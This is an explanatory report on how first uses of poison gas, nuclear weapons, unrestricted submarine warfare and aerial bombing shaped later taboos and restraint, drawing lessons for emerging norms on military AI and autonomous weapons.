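# How first uses of AI in conflict may set precedents or taboos that shape later restraint

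## What a weapons taboo is and how a first use can affect it

A weapons taboo is a prohibition on a means of fighting so strong that governments see breaking it as almost unthinkable, not just disadvantageous. The usual examples are the taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons. Armed forces had used both kinds of weapon before the present taboos took hold, which raises the question of whether the first use of a new weapon in war, together with the reaction to it, makes later use more or less acceptable. The question is now a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI), because militaries use AI to find targets and have begun to use it in weapons that attack on their own, while governments have agreed on few binding rules for either.

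One use of a weapon can make the next more or less likely. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's (2005) Nobel Prize lecture in economics, discusses this for the atomic bomb, which no country has used in war since 1945. If President Truman had used atomic bombs against the Chinese armies in Korea, would the years without another use still have impressed President Nixon in 1970? If Nixon had then used a few in Vietnam, would the Soviet Union have held back in Afghanistan, or Britain in the Falklands? Schelling answered that we do not know. The horror of Hiroshima might have repeated itself and left a heavier curse on the bomb, or the bomb might have proved an effective weapon, even one that reduced casualties on both sides. Schelling thought much might have depended on how carefully the user kept to military targets or plainly defensive purposes. A careful, successful attack may therefore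 do more to weaken a taboo than an atrocity would.

### Norm, taboo, precedent and customary law

A norm is a shared expectation among states about what conduct is acceptable, and it carries a moral judgment. It is distinct from behaviour, since states sometimes break norms they recognise. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the justifications states give for going against it. For example, the United States took some trouble to explain why it needed landmines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against them.

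Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition, associated with danger and with awful or unknown consequences for whoever breaks it. On this account, the nuclear taboo is the belief that using the bomb first is wrong, not the record of non-use, which could have other causes. Any nuclear use, however small, would cross a clear line and leave everyone in a changed world. The taboo exists partly because people believe it does. It does not have to be law, and the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against UN resolutions that call nuclear use illegal. Surveys give some reason to doubt how strongly people hold the belief, since majorities in the United States, Britain, France and Israel have endorsed a nuclear strike where it was the most effective option.

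"First use" can mean the first time anyone uses a type of weapon in a conflict, as at Hiroshima. In nuclear and chemical policy, it also means the first use by either side in a given war, as in a pledge of "no first use."

A first use can set a precedent, which is an act that others later cite, openly or tacitly, to justify or condemn another. Normalization occurs when repeated use without penalty makes a practice ordinary. Customary international law is harder to establish, because it binds states without a treaty only where their practice is extensive and they believe that the law requires or allows it.

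American drone strikes on suspected terrorists abroad show the differences between a precedent, an ordinary practice, customary law, a norm and a taboo. Each strike is a precedent that another government can cite when it wants to do the same. Years of strikes made the practice ordinary, at least in the United States, where 75 per cent of voters approved of it in a 2013 poll. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) points out that the strikes still fall well short of customary law, because both the dense practice and the legal belief it requires are missing. Whether there is a norm depends on what other governments have come to expect and accept, which is harder to establish. If drone strikes were taboo, officials would not consider them an option.

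### Why states leave a weapon unused

The most familiar explanation for why governments avoid using a weapon is deterrence, meaning that they expect retaliation in kind and decide the weapon is not worth using. But governments have also held back in a number of cases where nobody could have retaliated in kind. In *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 chapter on the chemical and nuclear taboos, Price and Tannenwald point to the American decision not to use gas against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands. They add that the United States left its atomic bombs unused through a decade of crises in which it had a virtual monopoly. They also ask why armies should have dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs or submarines, a difference that fear alone does not explain.

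Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, went further and called the deterrence account of nuclear non-use "either wrong or incomplete", while allowing some role for luck. "Incomplete" is easier to defend than "wrong". Schelling accepted that the prospect of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from striking each other. Wars between a country that has nuclear weapons and one that lacks them are therefore a better test of whether anything besides deterrence restrains their use.

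States may give up a weapon because it is not very useful, but stigma can also make a weapon less useful. Gas drifts with the wind and burdens supply lines, so armies may have lost little by not using it. But according to Price and Tannenwald, military staffs assessed gas favourably on many occasions and never settled how useful it was. Armies entered the Second World War unprepared for gas warfare partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Price and Tannenwald argue that its use might well have become routine without that opposition. This claim cannot be tested, but an army that has not trained with a weapon is likely to find it useless in war, whatever its potential.

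Tannenwald puts more weight on moral prohibition. People came to see the bomb as violating old principles in the laws of war, which require attackers to spare civilians and avoid destruction out of proportion to their aim. A protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons pressed this view against the wishes of the US government, which wanted to remain free to use the bomb. Opponents of the bomb rejected the traditional military view that technology is neutral and that a weapon's morality depends on how someone uses it. They considered the bomb itself unacceptable, however it was used, and they eventually prevailed. Current arguments about military AI involve much the same disagreement.

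A weapon's physics and chemistry do not determine whether it becomes taboo. Finnemore and Sikkink discuss Richard Price's history of the chemical weapons taboo, in which he argues that gas is no more terrible than other weapons and that its link with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban. This way of winning support for a new prohibition, by tying it to an accepted one, is known as grafting. The results can look arbitrary. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, notes that the Allies in the Pacific war found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive with flamethrowers, while some of them considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

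Legro's main comparison is hard to explain by moral condemnation alone. Between the world wars, governments and public opinion condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and gas. All three had military value, and at the outset of the war the countries involved wanted limits on all three. The limits on submarines broke down soon after the fighting began and those on bombing broke down later, but gas stayed out of use. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service played up enemy violations and stressed the advantages of escalation when a condemned method fitted those beliefs. If the method did not fit, the service suppressed inconvenient information and accepted incidents as accidents, whatever the evidence. The study covers accidents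 and unintended escalation between Britain and Germany, so it is less directly relevant to deliberate decisions to break such limits.

Schelling had another idea, which doesn't depend on morality or culture. Two enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a limit if both will recognise it without discussion. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used gas as an example. "No gas" is unambiguous, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. An army might propose to use gas only on soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these rules might even be fairer than a complete ban, but the enemy would have to guess which one was on offer. Nationality works in a similar way. Schelling later remarked that sending one company of American infantry to a war counts as deeper involvement than sending $5 billion worth of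 fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

So limits of this sort need a clear line between permitted and forbidden conduct that all sides can recognise without negotiation. They work badly where conduct differs only by degree. They are also hard to replace, because once one side breaks a limit, both sides may not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening. Tannenwald objects that people have to create such lines. They had to create the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as engineers built bombs small enough to blur it. This seems right, but it does not refute Schelling. Tannenwald's objection explains how "none" became the obvious limit, while Schelling's argument about guessing explains why "none" is easier to keep than "a little".

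These explanations lead to different expectations about a second use. If fear of retaliation restrains states, the next victim will be someone who cannot retaliate in kind. If usefulness determines whether states use a weapon, a successful first use will encourage others to copy it. On the moral account, much depends on how others react to the first use, and on whether critics condemn the weapon itself or only how it was used. Legro's approach focuses on the armed services and whether they wanted the weapon in the first place. Schelling's focuses on whether any recognisable line remains.

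### Norms from campaigns and norms from practice

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages by which an expectation spreads from a few governments to most of them: emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people, organisations or states that campaign for a new norm) try to win governments over. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards campaigned to protect the wounded and medical staff. Establishing that protection as a rule took a campaigner, an organisation (the later Red Cross) and a treaty, as well as horror at the battle.

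If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then join quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform and be well thought of. Once the norm is internalized, people stop debating it. Few people today, for example, discuss whether medics should have immunity in war.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. The campaign for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty countries, and some forty-eight more followed within twenty years. In May 1997, 60 governments supported the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, and by December 124 did. A ban achieves little without countries that make or use the weapon, so French and British support for the mine treaty mattered, although the norm still spread quickly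 without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that their model does not explain why tipping happens, and many proposed norms never reach the tipping point.

In this model, people argue first and most governments change their conduct afterwards. Bode and Huelss think the order is often reversed with autonomous weapons. An armed service adopts a system because it is fast, cheap or keeps soldiers out of danger. Engineers, trainers and operators develop a routine for working with it, and the routine becomes a procedural norm, a standard of what is functionally suitable inside an organisation, as opposed to a fundamental norm about what is morally right. Rival militaries follow to avoid falling behind. In time, people can come to see the efficient way as the right way, most easily where the two overlap, as they do in protecting a country's own troops. By the time diplomats negotiate,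 an unofficial standard already exists, and the public has had little say in it.

Bode and Huelss draw mainly on the American drone programme, and their article sets out a research agenda more than it tests the theory. The theory also needs to explain when practice fails to bring acceptance. Armies used gas for years in the First World War, for example, and states responded with a broader ban in 1925. Bode and Huelss also describe resistance inside the US military to handing attack decisions to software, including several cancelled programmes. Finnemore and Sikkink leave some room for habit, which they think can shift norms gradually and without anyone intending it. The two pairs differ more sharply over where to look for signs of a norm, with Finnemore and Sikkink favouring treaties, votes and public justifications, and Bode and Huelss favouring testing, training and everyday operations.

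### Rules before use, during early use and after long use

Ex ante regulation means making rules before anyone has used a weapon in battle, or used it widely. The ban on blinding lasers is the standard example, and China cited it in 2016 as a model for autonomous weapons. Armies lose little by giving up a weapon at this stage because none of them depends on it yet. But it is hard to know what to ban. Bode and Huelss compare two official definitions of an autonomous system. The American one covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The British one of 2017 required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which arguably excluded everything armies were likely to field soon. A treaty that used the British definition would therefore miss most of the weapons the American one covers.

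During early use, the definition gets easier because people can point to real systems and incidents, and routines are not yet fixed. The first users also discover an advantage during this period, and their rivals hurry to match it.

After a weapon has been used for a long time, there is plenty of evidence of its harm, but also stocks, budgets, trained units and many precedents for its use. Rules are still possible at that stage. Comprehensive restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons came only after their use in the world wars, and the landmine treaty came after decades of mine warfare.

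### Three military roles of AI

Military AI has several uses, and a rule that suits one may not cover another. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. The strike itself may use an ordinary bomb, so an inspector can't learn anything about the software from the crater. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. AI can also carry out cyber operations, finding weaknesses in computer networks, breaking in, and stealing data or disabling equipment.

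Bode and Huelss cite a scale of human supervision, by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, that shows how the line between recommending a target and attacking it can blur. At one end, a person deliberates about a specific target before any attack. Further along, a person chooses from a list of targets suggested by a program. Further still, the program selects the target and gives the person a limited time to veto it. A person with only seconds to object has formal authority but little chance to exercise judgment. This is why many governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must retain real judgment over the use of force, not just formal approval. The main forum for that argument has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

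Some weapons can also change modes. South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun from the 2000s, can in theory detect, select and fire on a person without human intervention, and it remains unclear how easily its operators could switch it to do so. Schelling's kind of limit is hard to establish here, because differences in autonomy are a matter of degree and the enemy cannot see them. These differences also complicate attribution, or establishing who carried out an act and by what means. After a missile strike, the victims may know which army fired but not whether a person chose the target. After a cyberattack, they may not know who attacked them either.

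## Poison gas: banned in 1899, used in 1915, largely withheld in the Second World War

Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had developed one. In 1915 armies were using gas on a huge scale, but the main enemies in the Second World War did not use it against each other. The first large-scale use of gas therefore broke an existing rule without permanently ending restraint.

### The 1899 declaration

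The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned the use of projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It did not cover other ways of spreading gas. It applied only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed if a non-signatory joined the fighting.

Price and Tannenwald think the delegates accepted the 1899 ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate and naval strategist, objected, and the United States did not join. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes Mahan's remark that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had eventually adopted them anyway. Mahan also argued that nobody could yet prove gas shells to be inhumane, which is a problem for any rule made before a weapon exists.

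Unusually, the declaration banned the use of gas shells against soldiers as well as civilians. A ban only on shelling towns with gas would have implied that gas was acceptable on the battlefield. The declaration was close to the "no gas" rule that Schelling later thought easiest to keep, but it covered only gas delivered by shells.

### Ypres and the German defence

Armies tried other chemicals in the First World War before they used chlorine. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, French troops fired tear gas from rifle grenades in August 1914. German guns fired irritants at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915. These attacks had little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud over British, Canadian, French and Algerian positions.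 The gas killed about a thousand men, but the German army failed to turn the surprise into a lasting gain.

Cylinders are not projectiles, so Germany had arguably kept to the letter of the declaration. Hansard (1915), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that a member asked that May whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, the junior war minister, conceded that the text covered only projectiles, but replied that its purpose was obviously to stop the gas, however an army released it.

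German newspapers offered further defences in June. New Zealand's Evening Post reported a semi-official one from the Cologne Gazette in *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915). The Gazette claimed that the Hague rule was meant to prevent needless killing, as when gas shells fall on men who cannot see them coming. It argued that gas carried by the air merely drove soldiers out of a position, much as flooding did, and that Germany's enemies had already used water as a weapon in Flanders.

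An official press report, the *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), accused France of using gas first and reprinted a French War Ministry memo from February as proof. The memo describes grenades and cartridges whose vapours irritated the eyes, nose and throat and were "not deadly, at least when small quantities are used". The memo is poor evidence that France had done anything comparable to Ypres, but the accusation shows how a mild first use can become a precedent for a much worse one.

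These defences accepted that there was a ban and disputed who had broken it. According to Price and Tannenwald, Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with howitzers. If other governments had accepted that, they would have had no reason to treat gas differently from any other weapon.

Britain replied with its own chlorine at Loos in September 1915. Germany introduced phosgene that December and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas burns the skin and can injure people days after an attack. Artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas over the course of the war, so the distinction between cylinders and shells soon stopped mattering. 1914-1918-online puts gas casualties, killed and wounded, at about 496,000 for the four countries with dependable figures: 186,000 British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American. Watts cites estimates for all the armies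 of up to 66 million gas shells and more than a million soldiers affected.

Most writers conclude that the 1899 declaration failed. Watts mentions a more favourable reading, that the ban helps explain why both sides held back from using gas for a considerable part of the war. The early trials with tear gas and irritants count against this. Both armies were experimenting within months, and poor results seem to have delayed them at least as much as the law did.

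### From the armistice to the Geneva Protocol

The horror of the trenches was only part of the reason for a new ban. Price and Tannenwald describe a publicity campaign in Britain and the United States in which chemical companies seeking tariffs and army gas departments trying to avoid being shut down exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas made the same frightening predictions, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the public pressed for a ban. Yet gas was easier to defend against than other recent offensive weapons.

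At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban on first use instead. He would have settled for the weaker rule if other delegations had resisted strongly, but they did not. Those delegations thought they were repeating the 1899 declaration and a clause of the Versailles Treaty, and they expected to go on preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

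The Protocol prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological methods, closing the gap that Germany had used at Ypres. It described the ban on gas as already part of international law. Major powers then attached reservations. Under France's, which was typical, the Protocol would bind France only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. In effect, the Protocol banned first use but allowed retaliation. It also did not ban stockpiling, as Lena Trabucco points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution.

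The United States and Japan both stayed outside the Protocol before the Second World War. In Washington, at least, politicians still disagreed in the 1920s about whether gas was inhumane. In the US Senate, David Reed complained that the Protocol would prevent the country "from using gas against the next savage race" it fought, and argued that blinding such an enemy for an hour was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel.

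### Why the main enemies held back

Deterrence is the obvious explanation for why poison gas was largely withheld in 1939–45, and Japan's conduct supports it. According to the blog post *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (Far Outliers, 2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the army use poison gas in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the chief of staff explicitly forbade it. This time, Japan risked fighting Western countries that had gas of their own.

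The standard counterexample, the American decision not to use gas in the Pacific, is less clear than it looks, because a government can be deterred by the threat of retaliation against its allies. American policy is usually described as automatic retaliation for any Axis gas attack on the Allies. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with that description, and that the policy above all reflected the alliance behind it. If the United States had used gas in the Pacific, Germany might have started using gas in Europe, where British cities were within range of its bombers.

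Price and Tannenwald give other examples of restraint without a threat of retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. They also list the Soviet war in Afghanistan, but the US State Department alleged in 1980 that Soviet forces had used chemical weapons there. Even without that case, deterrence does not explain every case of restraint.

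Legro attributes this restraint to military culture, arguing that gas did not suit the way British and German forces wanted to fight. The practical burdens of gas support this explanation. Troops who attack with it may have to fight in protective clothing, and later American research cited by Watts found that such clothing limits movement, communication and endurance. An army that relies on speed therefore has good reason to dislike gas.

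Legro's argument about military culture has difficulty explaining Japan's conduct. Japan's army had been making gas secretly since 1929, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, and used it extensively. Its culture clearly did not rule gas out, yet Japan did not use it against Western opponents. Germany also raises a question about where a military culture opposed to gas comes from, since its army had led the development of gas only a generation earlier.

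Price's explanation starts with the 1899 declaration. Because it had already singled out gas, governments could treat the use of gas in the First World War as a violation and present each later ban as a restatement of an old rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the interwar agreements would have been possible without it. Governments came to see the use of gas as a threshold, which helps to explain why they feared gas attacks in a way they did not fear firebombing.

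The link with poison also helped. Defenders in 1915 called the German attacks "poisonous". Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes how the legal debate after Ypres drew on the long history of poisoned weapons. In a memoir that Watts quotes, a British officer calls gas "mean and treacherous" and says it did more harm to the mind than to the body.

But an early ban doesn't guarantee restraint. Governments also restricted bombing from balloons in 1899, and that did not protect cities in either world war. Luck also contributed to the restraint on gas, through a publicity campaign that backfired and an American secretary of state who met little opposition.

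The three explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Japan's orders suggest that fear of retaliation determined which enemies an army would spare. Legal and moral opposition set gas apart from other weapons, and military culture made commanders less inclined to look for an excuse to use it. For the period before 1945, deterrence looks like the most immediate cause and the prohibition the underlying one. The prohibition was not strong enough to work alone, since it did not protect people who could not retaliate.

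### Violations and whom the rule protected

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, against troops and civilians. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which failed to impose effective sanctions. Italy claimed that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", whereas Germany had argued that gas was humane. The 1899 declaration applied only among its signatories, and Italy relied on the same idea that the rules protected only members of a group.

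Some observers concluded that gas would be routine in the next European war. Others thought, correctly, that Europeans followed different rules in colonial wars than in wars with each other. The attacks therefore weakened the rule against gas between European powers less than they weakened any hope that it covered everyone.

China complained to the League about Japanese gas attacks from 1937, but the League responded with little more than statements. After the war, prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial dropped the charges over gas attacks in China, and nobody was held legally responsible. The failure to prosecute may have done more lasting harm than the League's inaction, because a conviction would have shown that the rule against gas protected Chinese victims too.

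Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the war's last year. Even then it said it supported the general prohibition and claimed a right to defend its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics in July 1988, "You are living on a civilized continent." Aziz was using the language of civilization to excuse Iraq, where Italy had used it to exclude its victim. Price and Tannenwald see it as progress that neither government tried to revive the case for gas as a humane weapon. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price added that violators who refuse to acknowledge using gas help, in a curious way, to mark it as aberrant.

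That is a reasonable way to judge whether a norm exists, but a poor measure of whether it protects anyone. A government may deny an attack simply to avoid punishment, and Iraq's professed support for the rule did not help its victims. More encouragingly, Watts cites a figure of only six armed conflicts in the twentieth century, out of hundreds, in which anyone used chemical weapons.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the norm today

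The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 removed the main weaknesses of the Geneva Protocol. It bans the production, possession and transfer of chemical weapons as well as their use, and its parties give up the right to retaliate with gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. Trabucco contrasts this with AI, since inspectors can count and destroy chemical stocks while algorithms leave few physical traces. Some Arab governments opposed the Convention because Israel kept its undeclared nuclear weapons, but they were objecting to the rules on who could possess which weapons and did not defend using gas.

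Syria became the main test of the norm against chemical weapons. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) called the August 2013 attack there the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in about 25 years. It moved the United States and others towards action when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, a University of Virginia thesis, Chelsea German asks why the response differed so much from the responses to all earlier violations, and points to the Convention as an explanation.

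Syria joined the Convention under pressure. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides denied using gas and the outcry was widespread. This was too optimistic about Syria. Nerve gas killed civilians there again in 2017, and the United States launched air strikes on the Syrian military in 2017 and 2018. Bashar al-Assad's government had also hidden some of its weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, after Assad's fall. Shatta (2026), writing for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that the new government announced the destruction of a first chemical missile that November.

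Russia has also put the norm under pressure. In March 2018, Russian assassins used a Novichok nerve agent against the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021, *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*). The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and Dutch and German intelligence services made the same accusation in 2025. Russia denies it.

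Clearing up old chemical weapons is slow and depends on funding. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned on Chinese territory (Global Times, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026). A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

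## Submarines and city bombing: limits that gave way in war

Before the Second World War, governments also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of towns, and wrote rules on both. Restraint largely held for gas, but it failed for submarines and bombing. By 1945 both sides had sunk merchant ships without warning and burned cities from the air.

### Submarines and the duty to warn and rescue

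The older rules of naval war let a warship attack enemy warships on sight, but not merchant ships. It had to stop a merchant ship, inspect its papers and cargo (a procedure called visit and search) and get the people on board to safety before sinking it. These rules suited cruisers, but a submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink one that surfaced to give a warning. The 1899 Hague conference had rejected a proposal to ban submarines altogether, according to *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990).

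Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915, limited its attacks after American protests, and resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917. Its submarines then sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, in the zone without warning. The United States declared war that April, partly in response.

According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, Germany argued that merchant ships sailing in convoys or under orders to attack submarines were doing the work of warships, and that the announced zone gave neutrals fair notice to stay out. It also argued that its submarines were doing much the same thing as Britain's long-distance blockade, which surface ships enforced with guns. Britain and the United States rejected these arguments and insisted that submarines follow the old procedure.

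At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, which its delegate Lord Lee called "a weapon of murder and piracy". The other powers deplored how Germany had used submarines but wanted to keep their own. An American advisory committee predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare. When the Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, the American Elihu Root replied that everyone already understood the term. Leaving it undefined was a serious omission, because Germany's whole argument had been about which ships still counted as merchant ships. The resulting treaty would have allowed violators to be tried as if for piracy, but France refused to ratify it and it never took effect.

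The rule survived in a 1930 naval treaty and then in the London Protocol of 1936, which had no time limit. Under the Protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land or another ship was close enough, given the weather. Governments had dropped the criminal penalty and had still not defined a merchant ship.

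Germany put the Protocol into the prize code it gave to submarine commanders, who at first made some effort to follow its spirit. Britain had told its merchant captains in 1938 that they could open fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and it later told them that the enemy had done so. By 17 October 1939, about six weeks into the war, Germany had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. Armed merchant ships made it dangerous for submarines to surface, and attacks by submerged submarines gave merchant ships more reason to carry guns. Each side could therefore present its actions as a response to the other's.

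The United States had entered the First World War in 1917 partly over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it adopted the practice on the first day of its war with Japan. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy secretly ordered the Pacific Fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." The order came too soon to be a response to any Japanese campaign against merchant shipping. Because it was secret, it also gave neutral ships no warning, although few were sailing in the Pacific.

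### The judgment on Dönitz

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy, ordered submarine commanders in early 1940, "Do not pick up survivors and take them with you." On 12 September 1942 the submarine U-156 sank the British troopship Laconia and found that it was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. Its captain attempted a rescue, radioing for help without using code and promising not to attack rescue ships if they left him alone. Four days later an American bomber attacked the submarine while it was towing lifeboats. Dönitz then issued a stricter order forbidding all rescues, including handing over food and water. He used the collapse of the limits on bombing to excuse abandoning this rule at sea, telling crews to be harsh because the enemy had no regard for women and children when bombing German cities.

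In 1946, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships. But it found that he had violated the Protocol by having neutral ships sunk in the German zones, since governments had known about such zones in 1936 and had made no exception for them. Harbin explains in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* that the tribunal also found that his orders against rescue violated the Protocol.

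Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, asked to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. The American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted that the tribunal allow it. Nimitz answered that US submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would put the submarine at undue additional risk or keep it from continuing its mission. The tribunal convicted Dönitz but did not count the submarine violations towards his ten-year sentence, in part because the United States had fought in the same way.

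Mallison and Mallison think Dönitz's conviction was a mistake. Britain had drawn nearly all neutral shipping into its war effort, partly by refusing port facilities to ships without a British warrant, so in their view those ships were lawful targets. Harbin thinks Nimitz's answers proved that the Protocol was impractical. Neither argument applies to everything Dönitz did. A neutral ship's usefulness to Britain does not justify refusing food and water to people in a lifeboat when a submarine could safely provide them.

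The tribunal upheld the rule but removed the penalty, so Allied conduct weakened the Protocol without repealing it. The Protocol still binds the United States, but the US Navy's handbook lists wide exceptions. One applies where the enemy has integrated its merchant ships into its war effort and following the Protocol would endanger the submarine or prevent it from completing its mission. In a long war between naval powers, this exception could excuse most attacks on merchant ships.

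The submarine rule was also different in kind from the ban on gas. An army could obey the gas ban by leaving its shells in storage, but a navy had to use its submarines without their main advantage and decide ship by ship which vessels were really merchant ships. Britain's proposal to abolish submarines would have set a much clearer boundary, but Britain, as the leading surface naval power, also had the most to gain from it.

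### The balloon ban of 1899 and why it lapsed

Governments first tried to ban aerial bombing before they had aircraft capable of it. Russia proposed the ban at The Hague in 1899. Parks attributes Russia's call for the conference to money, since Austria was about to buy a field gun that fired six times as fast as Russia's. Smaller countries liked the idea of denying richer ones a new weapon. A subcommittee voted for a permanent ban.

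Nine days later the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, tried to reopen the question. He said that balloons could not be steered and that their bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that an accurate airship might one day decide a battle at a critical point while sparing people elsewhere. The conference accepted his proposal for a five-year ban, which ran from September 1900 to September 1905.

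Crozier probably saved the ban by making it temporary, because the major powers would not have accepted a permanent one. But he also based it on the inaccuracy of bombing from balloons, an objection that better aircraft would remove. The gas declaration had no expiry date and did not depend on accuracy.

By the time governments met again at The Hague in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships and the Wright brothers had flown. Governments now split over renewing the ban, largely according to the aircraft they had. France, the leading air power, opposed renewal. Germany had a large fleet of airships, and Russia was quickly building one. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but supported the second because it had hardly any military aircraft and worried that air power would undermine its navy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons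 Declaration* (2026), 27 of 44 countries were in favour. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia were among those that did not sign.

The new declaration was meant to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so it is formally still in force. Like the gas declaration, it applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, according to the Dutch government's register (overheid.nl, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*, 1907). Italy, which had never signed, invaded Ethiopia two months later and bombed it from the air.

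In 1907 the conference adopted a French substitute that extended the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means", which included aircraft. But Parks explains that "undefended" meant a town that enemy troops could simply walk into, which made little sense for a city far behind the front. When German airships began raiding Britain in the First World War, officials hesitated to put anti-aircraft guns around London in case this made it a defended town and a lawful target.

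### From Libya to Guernica

In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a body of legal scholars, said air warfare was acceptable so long as it was no more dangerous to civilians than war on land or at sea. That November, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, an Italian airman, Lieutenant Gavotti, dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on the Ain Zara oasis near Tripoli. Neither country had ratified the 1907 declaration, so it did not apply to their war.

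The French and British armed forces went on to bomb people in Morocco, Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. In *Legal technologies*, Wilke and Doutaghi examined what American and British international lawyers wrote about bombing between 1908 and 1935. They found that after the First World War, these lawyers wrote almost only about the raids inside Europe. The first use of bombing had therefore set a military precedent that drew little legal scrutiny, because the victims lived where lawyers did not expect the same rules to apply.

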